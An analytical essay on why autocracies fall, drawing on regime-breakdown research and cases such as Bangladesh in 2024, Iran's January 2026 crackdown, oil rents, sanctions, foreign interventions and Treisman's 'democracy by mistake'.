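Students in Bangladesh began protesting in July 2024 over quotas for government jobs. Police, paramilitaries and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, and the government imposed a curfew, deployed the army and cut off the internet. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces. The interim government that replaced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina listed just over 800 dead.

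On 3 August the army chief, General Waker-Uz-Zaman, met his officers. According to The Week's *Revealed* (2026), which draws on the newspaper *Prothom Alo*, the officers explained why they would not fire on civilians. One reason was that their weapons were too powerful, since a single round from an armoured vehicle could kill five to seven people.

On the night of 4 August 2024, Bangladesh's army chief and his generals decided that troops would not shoot to enforce a new curfew. He then told Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown, according to the Reuters report *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024). Hasina fled to India on 5 August.

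General Waker-Uz-Zaman was related to Hasina by marriage and had been in his post for only about six weeks, so a ruler can't rely on choosing the right commander. His army also had something to lose by shooting. Bangladesh is one of the largest contributors of troops to UN peacekeeping, and its soldiers value the extra pay. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, later said his office had warned the army it could lose this role if it joined the crackdown. The army said it had received no such message.

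The army's refusal to shoot may have brought Hasina down, or military leaders may have refused because she was already losing. The Week reports that they decided not to shoot on the night of 4 August, the same night they realized the government would not survive. The meeting on 3 August suggests that officers were reluctant before then. But these accounts come largely from people inside or close to the army, who have good reason to emphasize the officers' conscience over their self-interest.

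Hasina's police kept shooting until the end. Her government fell because they could not control the crowds alone and the army would not take over from them.

### Iran in January 2026

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike after the currency fell to record lows. The protests spread to all 31 provinces, and many protesters demanded the end of the Islamic Republic. On 8 January the government cut off the internet and mobile phones nationwide, and that night and the next day its forces shot people across the country.

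A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that Iranian security forces had used tear gas and then fired metal pellets at protesters who posed no imminent threat. They also fired rifles from rooftops and shot people from behind. *UN: Iranian Authorities Committed Crimes Against Humanity* (Center for Human Rights in Iran, 2026) reports that one Tehran hospital treated more than 700 people for eye injuries in three days. The mission concluded that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity.

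Estimates of the number of dead vary widely:

- Iran's government gave a total of 3,117. TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026) reports that it described 2,427 of them as civilians and security forces and the rest as "terrorists".
- Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, published a list of more than 4,200 people in September and called it a minimum, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*.
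- HRANA, a US-based group with a network of activists in Iran, had counted 7,002 dead by February. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *Iran protest death toll exposed*, adds that it was still checking nearly 12,000 more cases.
- The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* cites estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 without showing how anyone reached them.

The UN mission could not establish a total, but it had strong grounds to believe the true figure was significantly higher than the government's. The documented cases make the government's figure implausible, but the highest estimates remain unverified.

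Of the deaths that Iran Human Rights could date, 91 percent (3,356) occurred on 8 and 9 January, in cities across 30 provinces. Many local commanders must therefore have carried out similar orders at about the same time. No large unit is publicly known to have refused, although the blackout would have hidden smaller refusals.

Radio Farda, citing Amnesty International, reported that the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia, the police and plainclothes agents fired. The regime therefore relied mainly on forces whose job includes suppressing unrest, and did not need the regular army's conscripts to do most of the shooting. Many of these forces had helped crush protests in 2009, 2019 and 2022, and could expect prosecution or revenge if the regime fell. The Guards also control large businesses and, unlike Bangladesh's army, could not expect to survive a change of regime intact.

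Iran's Revolutionary Guards don't fit well with the finding that forces built to prevent coups tend to defect. The country's new rulers created them in 1979 partly as a counterweight to the Shah's old army, but decades of ideological recruitment and a growing role in internal security may have made them more reliable than a typical presidential guard.

The government also tried to influence what its forces believed. Ali Larijani, then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, described the protests on 9 January as urban terrorism, which would make it easier for a soldier to justify shooting. The blackout made it hard for a unit in one city to learn whether units elsewhere were hesitating. Many people who went out on 9 January did not know how many had died the night before, according to testimony that Iran Human Rights collected. But Hasina had also cut off the internet, so a blackout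 is not enough when the generals can still talk to each other.

After Khamenei's killing in February, analysts again asked whether the security forces would stay loyal. Ynetnews' *Khamenei killing shatters Iran's order, triggers high-stakes succession race*, a republished Reuters report, quotes Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, who was not sure that even the Guards could save the regime if rank-and-file officials decided it had no future. The security forces did not break with the regime in the following months, but they had a foreign enemy to fight, which is a very different test of loyalty from another order to shoot Iranians.

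## Do economic crises and lost revenue bring autocracies down?

Syria's regime fell in 2024 after its soldiers' pay had become almost worthless, while Iran's survived the protests that followed a currency collapse a year later. An economic crisis can threaten an autocracy in three ways. Citizens become poorer and may protest. The ruler may run short of money for the generals, party bosses and businessmen in his coalition. And the state may be unable to pay its soldiers, police and officials, who then stop turning up or find someone else to work for. Djuve and colleagues note that a sudden crisis can also lead people to protest at the same time, because everyone can see it and guess that others are angry too.

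These dangers don't always arrive together. Suppose a ruler collects $100 million a year and spends $50 million on services and subsidies for the public, $20 million on his coalition, and $30 million on soldiers and officials. If his revenue drops by 40 percent, he can cut public spending to $10 million and still pay his coalition, soldiers and officials in full. He has to cut their payments only if revenue drops by more than half.

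### Slow growth

Przeworski and his co-authors found that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships, but Geddes and colleagues pointed out that this finding applies only to democratization. Even the narrower finding is disputed. Djuve and colleagues cite an earlier article by Przeworski and Fernando Limongi as finding that crises made democratization more likely.

Djuve and colleagues counted every kind of breakdown. They estimated how the risk varied with a country's income and growth in the previous year, adjusting for its population, region and level of democracy, the calendar year, and the regime's age. In the Geddes data since 1946, growth ten percentage points lower was associated with 58 percent higher odds of breakdown. For an autocracy with the average annual risk of 4.9 percent, that would mean a risk of about 7.5 percent. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to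 more than double the odds.

The table shows their estimates as changes in the odds of breakdown. "Unclear" means chance could plausibly explain the result. All rows except the top one use their own data since 1789.

| Type of breakdown | Growth 10 points lower | Income half as high |
|---|---|---|
| All types, Geddes data since 1946 | +58% | +25% |
| All types, since 1789 | +16% | +13% |
| Coup | +9% | +16% (unclear) |
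| Popular uprising | +16% | +58% |
| War between states | +15% (unclear) | −10% (unclear) |
| Reform guided by incumbents | −10% (unclear) | +1% (unclear) |

Poverty matters most for uprisings, as we would expect if poor citizens have more grievances and poor governments have less to spend on repression. Slow growth raises the risk of both uprisings and coups, so insiders seem to react to it too. But slow growth doesn't seem to push rulers into reform.

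The effect of growth looks much smaller in data covering two centuries than in data since 1946. This may be partly because older income figures are reconstructions, and random errors in them would make a real effect look smaller. When Djuve and colleagues split the data by period, they found a clear effect of growth only between 1913 and 1995. Their estimate for the years after 1995 is slightly larger, but too imprecise to rule out chance.

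These estimates cover democracies as well as autocracies, and they don't show that recessions cause breakdowns, because unrest can also cause a recession. In Iran, striking oil workers cut exports in late 1978, before the monarchy fell. Using the previous year's growth reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The result for income is weaker. When Djuve and colleagues adjusted for each country's lasting characteristics, they could no longer rule out that the link between income and breakdown was due to chance, so poor countries may have fragile regimes for reasons other than poverty.

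### Does oil protect autocrats?

Rents are income that a state gets without taxing its citizens much, and oil is the best-known source. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low, buy support and pay his soldiers even if most of his citizens produce very little. AI might one day replace taxpayers and workers in a similar way.

Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil hinders democracy, using data on 157 countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states differ from other countries in lasting ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there, so oil can't be the reason it became one. Haber and Menaldo compared each of 163 countries with its own past, as far back as 1800, and found no sign that countries became less democratic as their oil income grew.

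Jørgen Andersen and Ross then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hold back democracy, but only after about 1980. Before governments nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the profits, so rulers had less to spend.

Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, traced much of the disagreement over oil and democracy to missing data. Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any country-year with a gap. Ross's 2001 analysis lost 42 countries this way and included too few autocracies with little or no oil, which made oil look worse for democracy than it was. Haber and Menaldo's main analysis lost 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never democratized, which biased its results in the opposite direction.

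Lall filled in the missing data by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the rest of the data and carries the uncertainty into the final result. Ross's original effect shrank to a fifth of its size and became unclear after adjustment for region. The post-1980 effect that Andersen and Ross had found remained.

Kristopher Ramsay tried to isolate the effect of oil income by using natural disasters in other regions, which change the oil price but shouldn't otherwise affect a country's politics. He found that higher oil income made the 48 producers in his study less democratic. Haber and Menaldo replied that large exporters often raise production to steady the price, so his result may partly reflect differences between large and small producers.

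### Protection from rival autocrats

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) studied 114 countries between 1947 and 2007 and found that those with more oil were less likely to become democracies. But when a country's oil income rose above its own average, only the risk that another autocracy would replace the regime fell. The paper estimates that halving a country's oil income would raise that risk from an average of 2.4 percent a year to about 3 percent.

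The published version of *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* also reports that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces as their oil income grows, which may deter coups. If so, oil helps autocrats survive more by paying soldiers than by keeping citizens content.

Lucas and Richter reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *State hydrocarbon rents, authoritarian survival and the onset of democracy* (2016). They collected data on governments' own income from oil and gas. In their analysis, this income hindered democratization by lowering taxes, but it did not protect rulers from rival elites.

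Wright and Frantz (2017), in *How oil income and missing hydrocarbon rents data influence autocratic survival*, replied that Lucas and Richter had entered a zero wherever a figure was missing, so an oil state that published no budget would count as having no oil money. When Wright and Frantz instead estimated the missing figures by multiple imputation, the effect on democratization disappeared, and oil and gas income again reduced the risk of a new dictatorship.

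Lall applied multiple imputation to the data of Wright and colleagues and found that oil reduced both the risk of democratization and the risk of losing power to rivals, though only after 1980. This doesn't settle the question. His result for democratization is borderline, and his enlarged sample has 5,675 country-years, while Geddes and colleagues recorded only 4,587 years of autocracy. About 1,100 of his country-years must therefore lie outside the regimes they identified, and it isn't clear what a regime failure would mean there. Three of these four analyses support the claim that oil protects autocrats from their rivals, but two of the three share authors.

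A fall in the oil price doesn't reliably bring down oil states either. When prices collapsed in the 1980s, protests became more common in the states that depended most on oil exports, but their regimes did not become noticeably less durable. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) describes a growing consensus that oil-rich autocrats easily suppress most kinds of pressure but struggle with violent challenges. Oil revenue can pay for an army, but the oil also gives rebels a reason to fight.

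### Sanctions

Foreign governments can try to cut a regime's income through sanctions. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2010 that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power but had little effect on party and military regimes. They argued that personalist rulers tend to rely on foreign aid and taxes on trade, which sanctions can reduce quickly, while party and military regimes were better able to raise other taxes and redirect spending to the people whose support they needed.

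A personalist ruler with oil is harder to hurt economically, because he can usually find a buyer. Saddam Hussein spent more than twelve years under UN sanctions and lost power only when the United States invaded in 2003. Shortages can even help a ruler if he decides who may import scarce goods. Iraqis came to depend on government rations, and smuggling enriched people close to Saddam.

Governments often impose sanctions after a coup or a massacre, when the target may already be in trouble, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. But the rulers most afraid of sanctions may give in to a threat alone, so studies of only imposed sanctions would miss some successes.

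### Indonesia and the Soviet Union

Indonesia's currency lost more than three quarters of its value against the dollar between mid-1997 and January 1998, and the economy shrank by about 13 percent in 1998. That May, the government raised fuel prices, security forces shot and killed four students at a university in Jakarta, and about a thousand people died in riots. President Suharto had survived protests before, but this time his allies abandoned him. The speaker of parliament told him to resign, and 14 ministers refused to join a new cabinet. He stepped down on 21 May.

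Thomas Pepinsky argued in a 2009 book that the Asian financial crisis split Suharto's coalition because its members wanted incompatible policies. Businessmen who could move their money abroad wanted to keep doing so, while those with factories and land in Indonesia wanted cheap credit and protection. Malaysia's rulers depended less on the first group, so they could restrict the flow of money out of the country without losing their main supporters. They stayed in power for another twenty years. Malaysia's recession was also milder, at about 7 percent, so the difference in coalitions may not fully explain why its rulers survived and Suharto did not.

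The Soviet state ran short of money before most of its citizens became much poorer. Oil prices fell by about half in 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol reduced one of the government's largest sources of tax revenue. In 1991 Russia and other republics withheld much of the revenue they owed the central government, which printed money to cover the gap. Officials and managers increasingly had reason to follow Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, who could offer them more than Gorbachev.

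But the republics could defy Moscow partly because Gorbachev had allowed competitive elections, so his political reforms also contributed to the fiscal collapse. Wright and colleagues classify the end of the Soviet regime as a transition to democracy, although their average result would lead us to expect a new autocracy when oil income falls.

### Venezuela and Zimbabwe

Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and nearly eight million people have left the country. Nicolás Maduro remained president until American forces captured him in January 2026. The postwar estimate of Djuve and colleagues implies that an average autocracy's risk of falling is 4.9 percent a year when its economy grows by 2 percent, and about 10 percent when it shrinks by 15 percent, roughly Venezuela's average rate during the collapse. At the higher risk, an autocracy would still have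 a 43 percent chance of lasting eight years, compared with 67 percent at the lower risk.

Maduro gave officers control of food distribution, mining and, for several years, the state oil company. They could make money from these posts, and from smuggling, even when their salaries were worth little. His intelligence services also watched the army closely and jailed officers they suspected of plotting. When the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called for a military uprising in April 2019, few soldiers joined him.

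Zimbabwe's economy shrank by 40 to 50 percent in the decade before 2008, and by the end of 2008 prices were doubling about once a day. Robert Mugabe's allies had received farms seized from white owners, and some could buy dollars cheaply from the central bank and resell them at a large profit. Ordinary soldiers had no such privileges, and in December 2008 some looted shops in Harare because they couldn't withdraw their pay.

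Mugabe had lost the first round of that year's presidential election and won the second only after his supporters' violence made his opponent withdraw. He then accepted a coalition government. In February 2009 its finance minister, the opposition's Tendai Biti, started paying soldiers and other state employees $100 a month in US currency. The payments helped stabilize a state whose army still supported Mugabe.

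The two regimes that survived, in Venezuela and Zimbabwe, had by far the worst economic collapses of the four, so the size of the contraction doesn't explain which ones survived. The clearest difference is that commanders in those two countries could still make money under their ruler, while many insiders in Indonesia and the Soviet Union expected to do better without theirs. Maduro and Mugabe were also more willing than Gorbachev to use force. Mass emigration from their countries took away many people who might have protested, and the emigrants sent money to relatives who stayed.

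But enriching commanders does not always keep an autocracy in power. Senior Syrian officers profited from a drug trade worth billions of dollars while their soldiers earned perhaps $20 a month, and in 2024 the soldiers stopped fighting for the regime and went home.

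## How often do foreign powers end autocracies?

A foreign army can end an autocracy even if the ruler's soldiers, police and officials stay loyal to him. Foreign powers have also helped end autocracies without invading. A regime can lose a war and then collapse at home, as Argentina's junta did after the Falklands War of 1982. A foreign government can secretly support a coup or a rebellion. Or a patron state can withdraw the money, arms or troops that help keep the regime in power.

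Only invasion is easy to find in the data, because researchers usually classify the other cases by what happened inside the country.

| Mechanism | How the data usually classify it | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or an imposed government | As a foreign ending | At most 17 of 223 endings, 1946–2010 |
| Defeat in war without occupation | As the coup or election that followed | No count |
| Covert action | As a coup or rebel victory | 14 successes in 50 American attempts during the Cold War |
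| Loss of a patron | As an election, uprising or rebel victory | No count, but about six Soviet allies between 1989 and 1993 |

Even the maximum of 17 is only one foreign ending for every 270 years of autocratic rule. Adding the six Soviet allies would raise the foreign share of endings from 8 to about 10 percent. Foreign intervention accounts for about 5 percent of the forced exits in Svolik's count of dictators.

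### Why the world wars were different

Foreign force was far more important before 1946. In Djuve and colleagues' data, which also cover democracies and colonies, wars between states and foreign interventions are separate categories, and each accounts for more regime endings since 1789 than popular uprisings do. Endings by foreign force peaked in the Napoleonic period and at the end of the Second World War, with smaller peaks in the 1860s and 1870s, when Italy and Germany absorbed many smaller states, and after the First World War.

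A war among great powers can end many regimes at once, because the winners often occupy all the losers and their allies. There has been no such war since 1945. For most of the time since, the superpowers also protected their allies, so invading a small dictatorship could mean fighting the United States or the Soviet Union. Most of the best-known invasions that ended autocracies were of countries without a protector willing to fight for them. Tanzania drove out Idi Amin in 1979, and the United States removed Manuel Noriega in Panama in 1989 and Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 2003.

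The Geddes data start in 1946, just after the largest wave of regime endings by foreign powers since Napoleon. The rate has been low since then, but there has been no world war in that period, and another world war could end many regimes within a few years.

### Covert action

Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist, used declassified documents to list secret American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She counted an attempt as a success if a US-backed government came to power.

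| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring a coup | 14 | 9 |
| Supporting armed groups | 36 | 5 |
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 66 | 26 (39%) |

O'Rourke's 2018 book gives a lower total of 64, which barely changes the success rate. The election results make the CIA look more effective than it was, because many of its candidates were already ahead. Most of those elections were also in democracies. Without them, the success rate drops to 28 percent.

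The difference between coups and rebellions fits what we know about coups. Plotters inside the army need to persuade other officers that they will win, and a promise of American support could help them do so, whereas rebels have to defeat the army. But the CIA probably sponsored coups where it had already found willing officers and turned to rebels where it hadn't, so the table doesn't show that the CIA could have done better by choosing coups everywhere.

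Not all the targets were autocracies, and covert action has created autocracies as well as ended them. The coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 removed elected governments, and the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* notes that Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile, then resisted giving it up.

### What follows an imposed change

Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied whether foreign-imposed regime change leads to democracy. They define it as one government forcing out the effective leader of another state, which remains formally independent. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, reports that their data include 107 cases since 1816. Not all of them ended autocracies. The earliest, Austria's 1821 intervention in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, drove revolutionaries from office and restored an absolute monarchy.

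In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes analysed 70 twentieth-century interventions. They matched each target with similar countries that had no intervention, because foreign powers tend to intervene in poor and divided states, which rarely become democratic anyway. On average, the targets became little more democratic than their matches. Democracies were no more successful than autocracies at democratising their targets, and the United States was no more successful than other democracies.

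The results were worst when the foreign power removed a leader but left his institutions in place. Efforts to build new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, worked mainly in countries that were already rich and socially homogeneous, or that had been democracies before. West Germany and Japan after 1945 had industrial economies and little ethnic division. In France, Belgium and the Netherlands, the Allies restored democracies that Germany had overthrown, so those cases provide little evidence about turning an autocracy into a democracy.

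Downes and Monten's evidence on institution-building is less clear than their conclusion suggests. Peceny points out that institution-building had a strong positive association with democracy across all 6,618 observations. Among the matched cases, the association was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce one at least that strong up to one time in ten. The matched comparison is fairer, but it has fewer cases and could miss a real effect.

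Peceny also thinks the definition leaves out relevant cases. It excludes peacekeeping missions that helped create democracies after civil wars, and American pressure on friendly dictators, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. Including these might make intervention look better. But the definition also excludes failed attempts, such as American support for the UNITA rebels in Angola, and including those would make intervention look worse.

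Civil war often follows regime change imposed from abroad. Downes found that more than 40 percent of states have one within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Downes's later book covers 120 cases up to 2008 and finds that trouble is especially likely if the target's army disintegrates, according to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). In Iraq, for example, the American occupation dissolved the army in 2003 and left hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs. Some of the other targets were already at war, so the interventions can't have caused all of the civil wars Downes counted.

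Michael Miller's 2021 book *Shock to the System* seems more hopeful. He examined 139 transitions to democracy since 1800 and found that more than nine in ten either followed a violent shock or involved an established ruling party that allowed democratic elections and later won power again. The shocks include coups, civil wars and assassinations, as well as defeat in a foreign war and the withdrawal of an autocratic patron. He argues that they leave the rulers insecure and give the opposition an opening.

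But most democratizations can follow shocks even if most shocks don't lead to democracy. If 300 shocks produced 45 democracies and another 15 democracies emerged without a shock, three quarters of the transitions would have followed a shock, even though 85 percent of the shocks didn't produce democracy. This is consistent with Geddes and colleagues' finding that fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy.

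### Who builds the client's army

Foreign powers have also spent heavily to keep autocrats in power. Adam Casey compiled data on every autocracy that was a client of a great power since the Second World War. In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), he reports that Soviet support reduced a client's risk of collapse, while support from the United States, Britain or France was not associated with survival.

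Casey attributes this to coups. Soviet advisers helped their clients build armies on the Soviet model, with party officials in the units and a secret police force that watched the officers, so a plotter had to assume that someone in his own headquarters was reporting on him. Western governments usually trained and equipped a professional army that was supposed to stay out of politics, but this gave its officers the weapons and independence they needed to seize power. Casey argues in his book, described in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), that Western aid helped create the conditions for the coups of the Cold War.

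If a patron eliminated the average coup risk of 1.7 percent a year, a regime's total failure rate would fall from 4.9 to 3.2 percent a year, and its chance of lasting thirty years would rise from 22 to 38 percent.

But the superpowers did not choose their clients at random. Many Soviet clients had ruling parties, and party regimes tend to last longer with or without a patron. The United States may also have given the most help to dictators who were already in trouble, which would hide any benefit. Casey's results are better evidence that Western support did not guarantee survival than that it had no effect.

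A regime can also copy the Soviet model without Soviet help. Literary Hub's *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War* describes how Iran's revolutionaries did this, partly by creating an organization to monitor the regular army's loyalty. China's army still answers to the Communist Party. Unlike foreign troops, such controls can remain in place after a foreign patron is gone.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

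Party control of the army had worked well against coups in Eastern Europe, but several governments there relied on Soviet troops to control their citizens. Those troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system, and announced the withdrawal of 50,000 soldiers from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

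Most Soviet troops stayed for the time being, but people had become less sure that Moscow would use them. Poland tested this first. Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest in June 1989, and in August the country got its first non-communist prime minister in over forty years. Moscow accepted the result. By the end of the year, communists had also lost control in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Hungary's communists had agreed to free elections.

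Regime data record these cases as lost elections or uprisings. That is accurate but incomplete, because people in Hungary and Czechoslovakia had tried to change their governments before and Soviet intervention had stopped them.

Soviet withdrawal wasn't enough to end every communist regime. According to Geddes and colleagues, 16 countries were communist in 1988. Five soon ceased to exist as states, Afghanistan fell to rival warlords, and five democratized. The other five regimes, in China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam, were still in power in 2014. Their rulers all had their own armies, which could suppress unrest without Soviet troops. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after it lost Soviet subsidies, but its army and police stayed loyal.

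Afghanistan shows the difference between losing a patron's troops and losing its aid. Soviet forces left in February 1989, and many observers expected President Najibullah to fall within months. He held on for three years with Soviet weapons, fuel and cash, using some of the cash to pay militias. Moscow ended this aid at the start of 1992. A major militia commander soon changed sides, and Najibullah lost power that April.

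Patrons can also help the opposition. *The Patron's Dilemma* (2012) examined 25 democratic openings in American client states during the Cold War. It argues that Washington's support depended on whether the democratic movement seemed able to govern, had popular backing and would preserve the alliance. In the Philippines in 1986, Corazon Aquino plausibly met all three conditions. The United States told Ferdinand Marcos to step down and flew him out of the country.

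### Syria in December 2024

With a great deal of foreign help, Bashar al-Assad survived the civil war that followed the 2011 protests. Iran sent advisers and militias, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, sent experienced fighters. In 2015, when rebels were gaining ground, Russia began an air campaign that turned the war in his favour.

By late 2024 Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled part of north-west Syria, attacked on 27 November and took Aleppo within days. Russia bombed the rebels but sent no large reinforcements, and Iran began evacuating its personnel. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

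Moscow chose not to save its allies in 1989, but in 2024 Assad's patrons had much less capacity to save him. It isn't clear that more bombing would have been enough, because aircraft can't hold a city after its defenders leave. Vladimir Putin later claimed that 30,000 government and pro-Iranian troops had abandoned Aleppo to 350 attackers, though he had an interest in blaming the Syrians and the numbers may be wrong.

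The soldiers' decision to leave may have depended on Assad's foreign patrons. A conscript who expected Russia and Hezbollah to turn the war around again would have had more reason to stay at his post. Years of outside help had also let Assad neglect his own army, which made losing that help more dangerous. Geddes and colleagues would classify the end of his regime as a rebel victory under their rules, so a count of regimes ended by foreign powers would leave it out.

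### Venezuela in 2026

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Two days later his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as president before a National Assembly in which his movement held 256 of the 285 seats. D'Avigneau (2026) concluded in *¿Indestructibles?*, an August report for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, that the dictatorship remained in place after Maduro's fall, now under Washington's supervision. The political scientist Aníbal Pérez-Liñán told D'Avigneau that foreign interventions tend to produce changes within a regime rather than replace it. He saw the same pattern in Iran, where the government survived the killing of Ali Khamenei.

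Maduro lost power, but as of August his regime had not ended. Rodríguez came from his inner circle, so under the Geddes rules this was a change of leader. Under Downes and Monten's definition, it was a foreign-imposed regime change, because another government had forced out the effective leader. Both descriptions are correct, but mixing the two kinds of data would lead to an overestimate of how often foreign powers end autocracies.

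American supervision makes Venezuela harder to place in the Geddes classification, which depends on who controls major policies. If Washington were deciding those policies, researchers could argue that the old regime had ended even though its members kept their posts. If the opposition won a free election and was allowed to take office, that would be much clearer evidence that the regime had ended. Downes and Monten's results give little reason to expect this soon, since the intervention in Venezuela is of the type least likely to bring democracy.

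### Regimes that nobody attacks

Governments usually invade when they expect to win, so the success rate of past invasions is higher than it would be against typical autocracies. Suppose an invader would defeat 90 percent of weak regimes but only 30 percent of strong ones, and four in five regimes are strong. If nine in ten of its targets are weak, it would win 84 percent of its wars, compared with 42 percent if it chose targets at random.

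Nuclear weapons are the clearest reason for foreign powers to leave a regime alone, but the historical record is weak evidence that they protect autocracies. No foreign army has overthrown a government that had them. Iraq had none when it was invaded in 2003, and Libya had given up its weapons programme years before NATO helped to topple Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. However, autocracies have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 170 years, mostly in the Soviet Union, Russia and China. At the average rate of one foreign ending every 270 years, there would be a better than even chance of seeing none in that time, even if the weapons made no difference. Russia and China would also be very hard to invade even if they had no nuclear weapons.

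The better argument for nuclear deterrence is that a ruler about to be overthrown by an invader has little reason not to use his nuclear weapons. But these weapons protect him only from foreign armies. The Soviet regime, for example, had about 30,000 nuclear warheads when it collapsed in 1991.

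## Why do some autocrats lose elections or reform themselves out of power?

Of the 223 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010, 59 ended when an opponent won an election, and others ended when insiders changed the rules. It isn't obvious why a ruler who controls the army, the courts and the vote count would let either happen. One explanation is that most of these rulers never meant to give up power, and another is that some expected to win fair elections.

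### Democracy by mistake

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) collected 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization. He dropped 46 in which he found no real democratic reform and wrote histories of the other 270, using more than 2,000 sources.

He counts a choice as a mistake if another feasible option had a better expected outcome for the ruler. This excludes gambles that had good odds but failed, and includes choices based on sound reasoning from false information.

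Mistakes contributed to 74 percent of democratizations, averaged across the eight definitions. Another 23 percent were deliberate, meaning that the ruler was still in place when the reforms began and had made no clear mistake. In the remaining 3 percent, the ruler fell without having made a clear mistake. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* gives the example of Ecuador's president, whom mass protests forced out in the 1930s during the Great Depression.

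| Mistake | Share of democratizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Paraguay's Alfredo Stroessner reshuffled disloyal officers but left them in command of troops |
| Repression that provoked more opposition | 22% | The shooting of students and a professor in Bangladesh in 1990 set off nationwide protests |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Chile's Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum he was sure he would win |
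| Failed domestic policy | 18% | Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Failed foreign policy | 17% | Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri assumed Britain would not fight for the Falklands |
| Dividing civilian supporters | 15% | Kenya's Daniel arap Moi picked an untested successor, and senior party figures defected |
| Refusing concessions | 13% | France's King Louis-Philippe would not enlarge the electorate even slightly in 1848 |
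| Too little repression or surveillance | 12% | Some rulers went on holiday while unrest spread |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms created conflicts he couldn't manage |
| Choosing a leader who dismantled or failed to defend the regime | 8% | Spain's Francisco Franco made Prince Juan Carlos his heir |

The shares add up to more than 74 percent because half of all episodes involved at least two mistakes. Better information, including from AI surveillance, could have prevented some of these mistakes, such as holding a vote the ruler was going to lose. But it might not have helped Louis-Philippe. His prime minister begged him to add 50,000 or 100,000 voters, and he refused because he would lose his majority.

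Treisman also tested five theories in which rulers introduce democracy on purpose. In the best known, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich give the poor the vote because the poor wouldn't trust them to keep a promise to share wealth once the threat of revolution had passed. Popular unrest preceded at least three quarters of democratizations, but only 4 to 6 percent fit the rest of the theory. The theory that democracy is a compromise between deadlocked factions fit the most cases, 16 percent. Altogether, 29 percent of cases fit at least one of the five theories.

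These shares don't show that mistakes make democratization more likely. Treisman studied only countries that democratized, and he makes no general causal claim. If 74 percent of the autocrats who survived had made similar mistakes, we couldn't use his figure to explain why the others fell. Historians also look harder for blunders after a ruler has lost. A second coder, working from the same sources, agreed with Treisman on 13 of 14 randomly chosen cases, but both knew how each case ended.

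A single mistake is also enough to put an episode in the largest group, even if someone later chose democracy deliberately. Spain is in that group because Franco trusted Juan Carlos and allowed Adolfo Suárez to rise, but Juan Carlos and Suárez dismantled the dictatorship on purpose. The 74 percent therefore includes many cases where someone in power wanted democracy.

### Conceding from strength

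Treisman doesn't count it as a mistake when rulers democratize because they expect to win. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong think several of Asia's strongest ruling parties democratized for this reason. In *The Strength to Concede* (2013), they argued that such a party wants to keep ruling but doesn't necessarily want to remain authoritarian, and that democracy only requires it to hold fair elections, which it can still win.

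Suppose a ruling party values unchecked power at 10, winning a fair election at 9, losing one at 4 (because it can win the next), and being overthrown at 0. If it has an 80 percent chance of surviving without reform, refusing to reform is worth 8 on average, and it should reform only if its chance of winning a fair election is above 80 percent. If its chance of surviving without reform falls to 65 percent, it should reform if its chance of winning is above 50 percent. Slater and Wong therefore expect parties to concede soon after their power has peaked, when they have had a warning but can still win.

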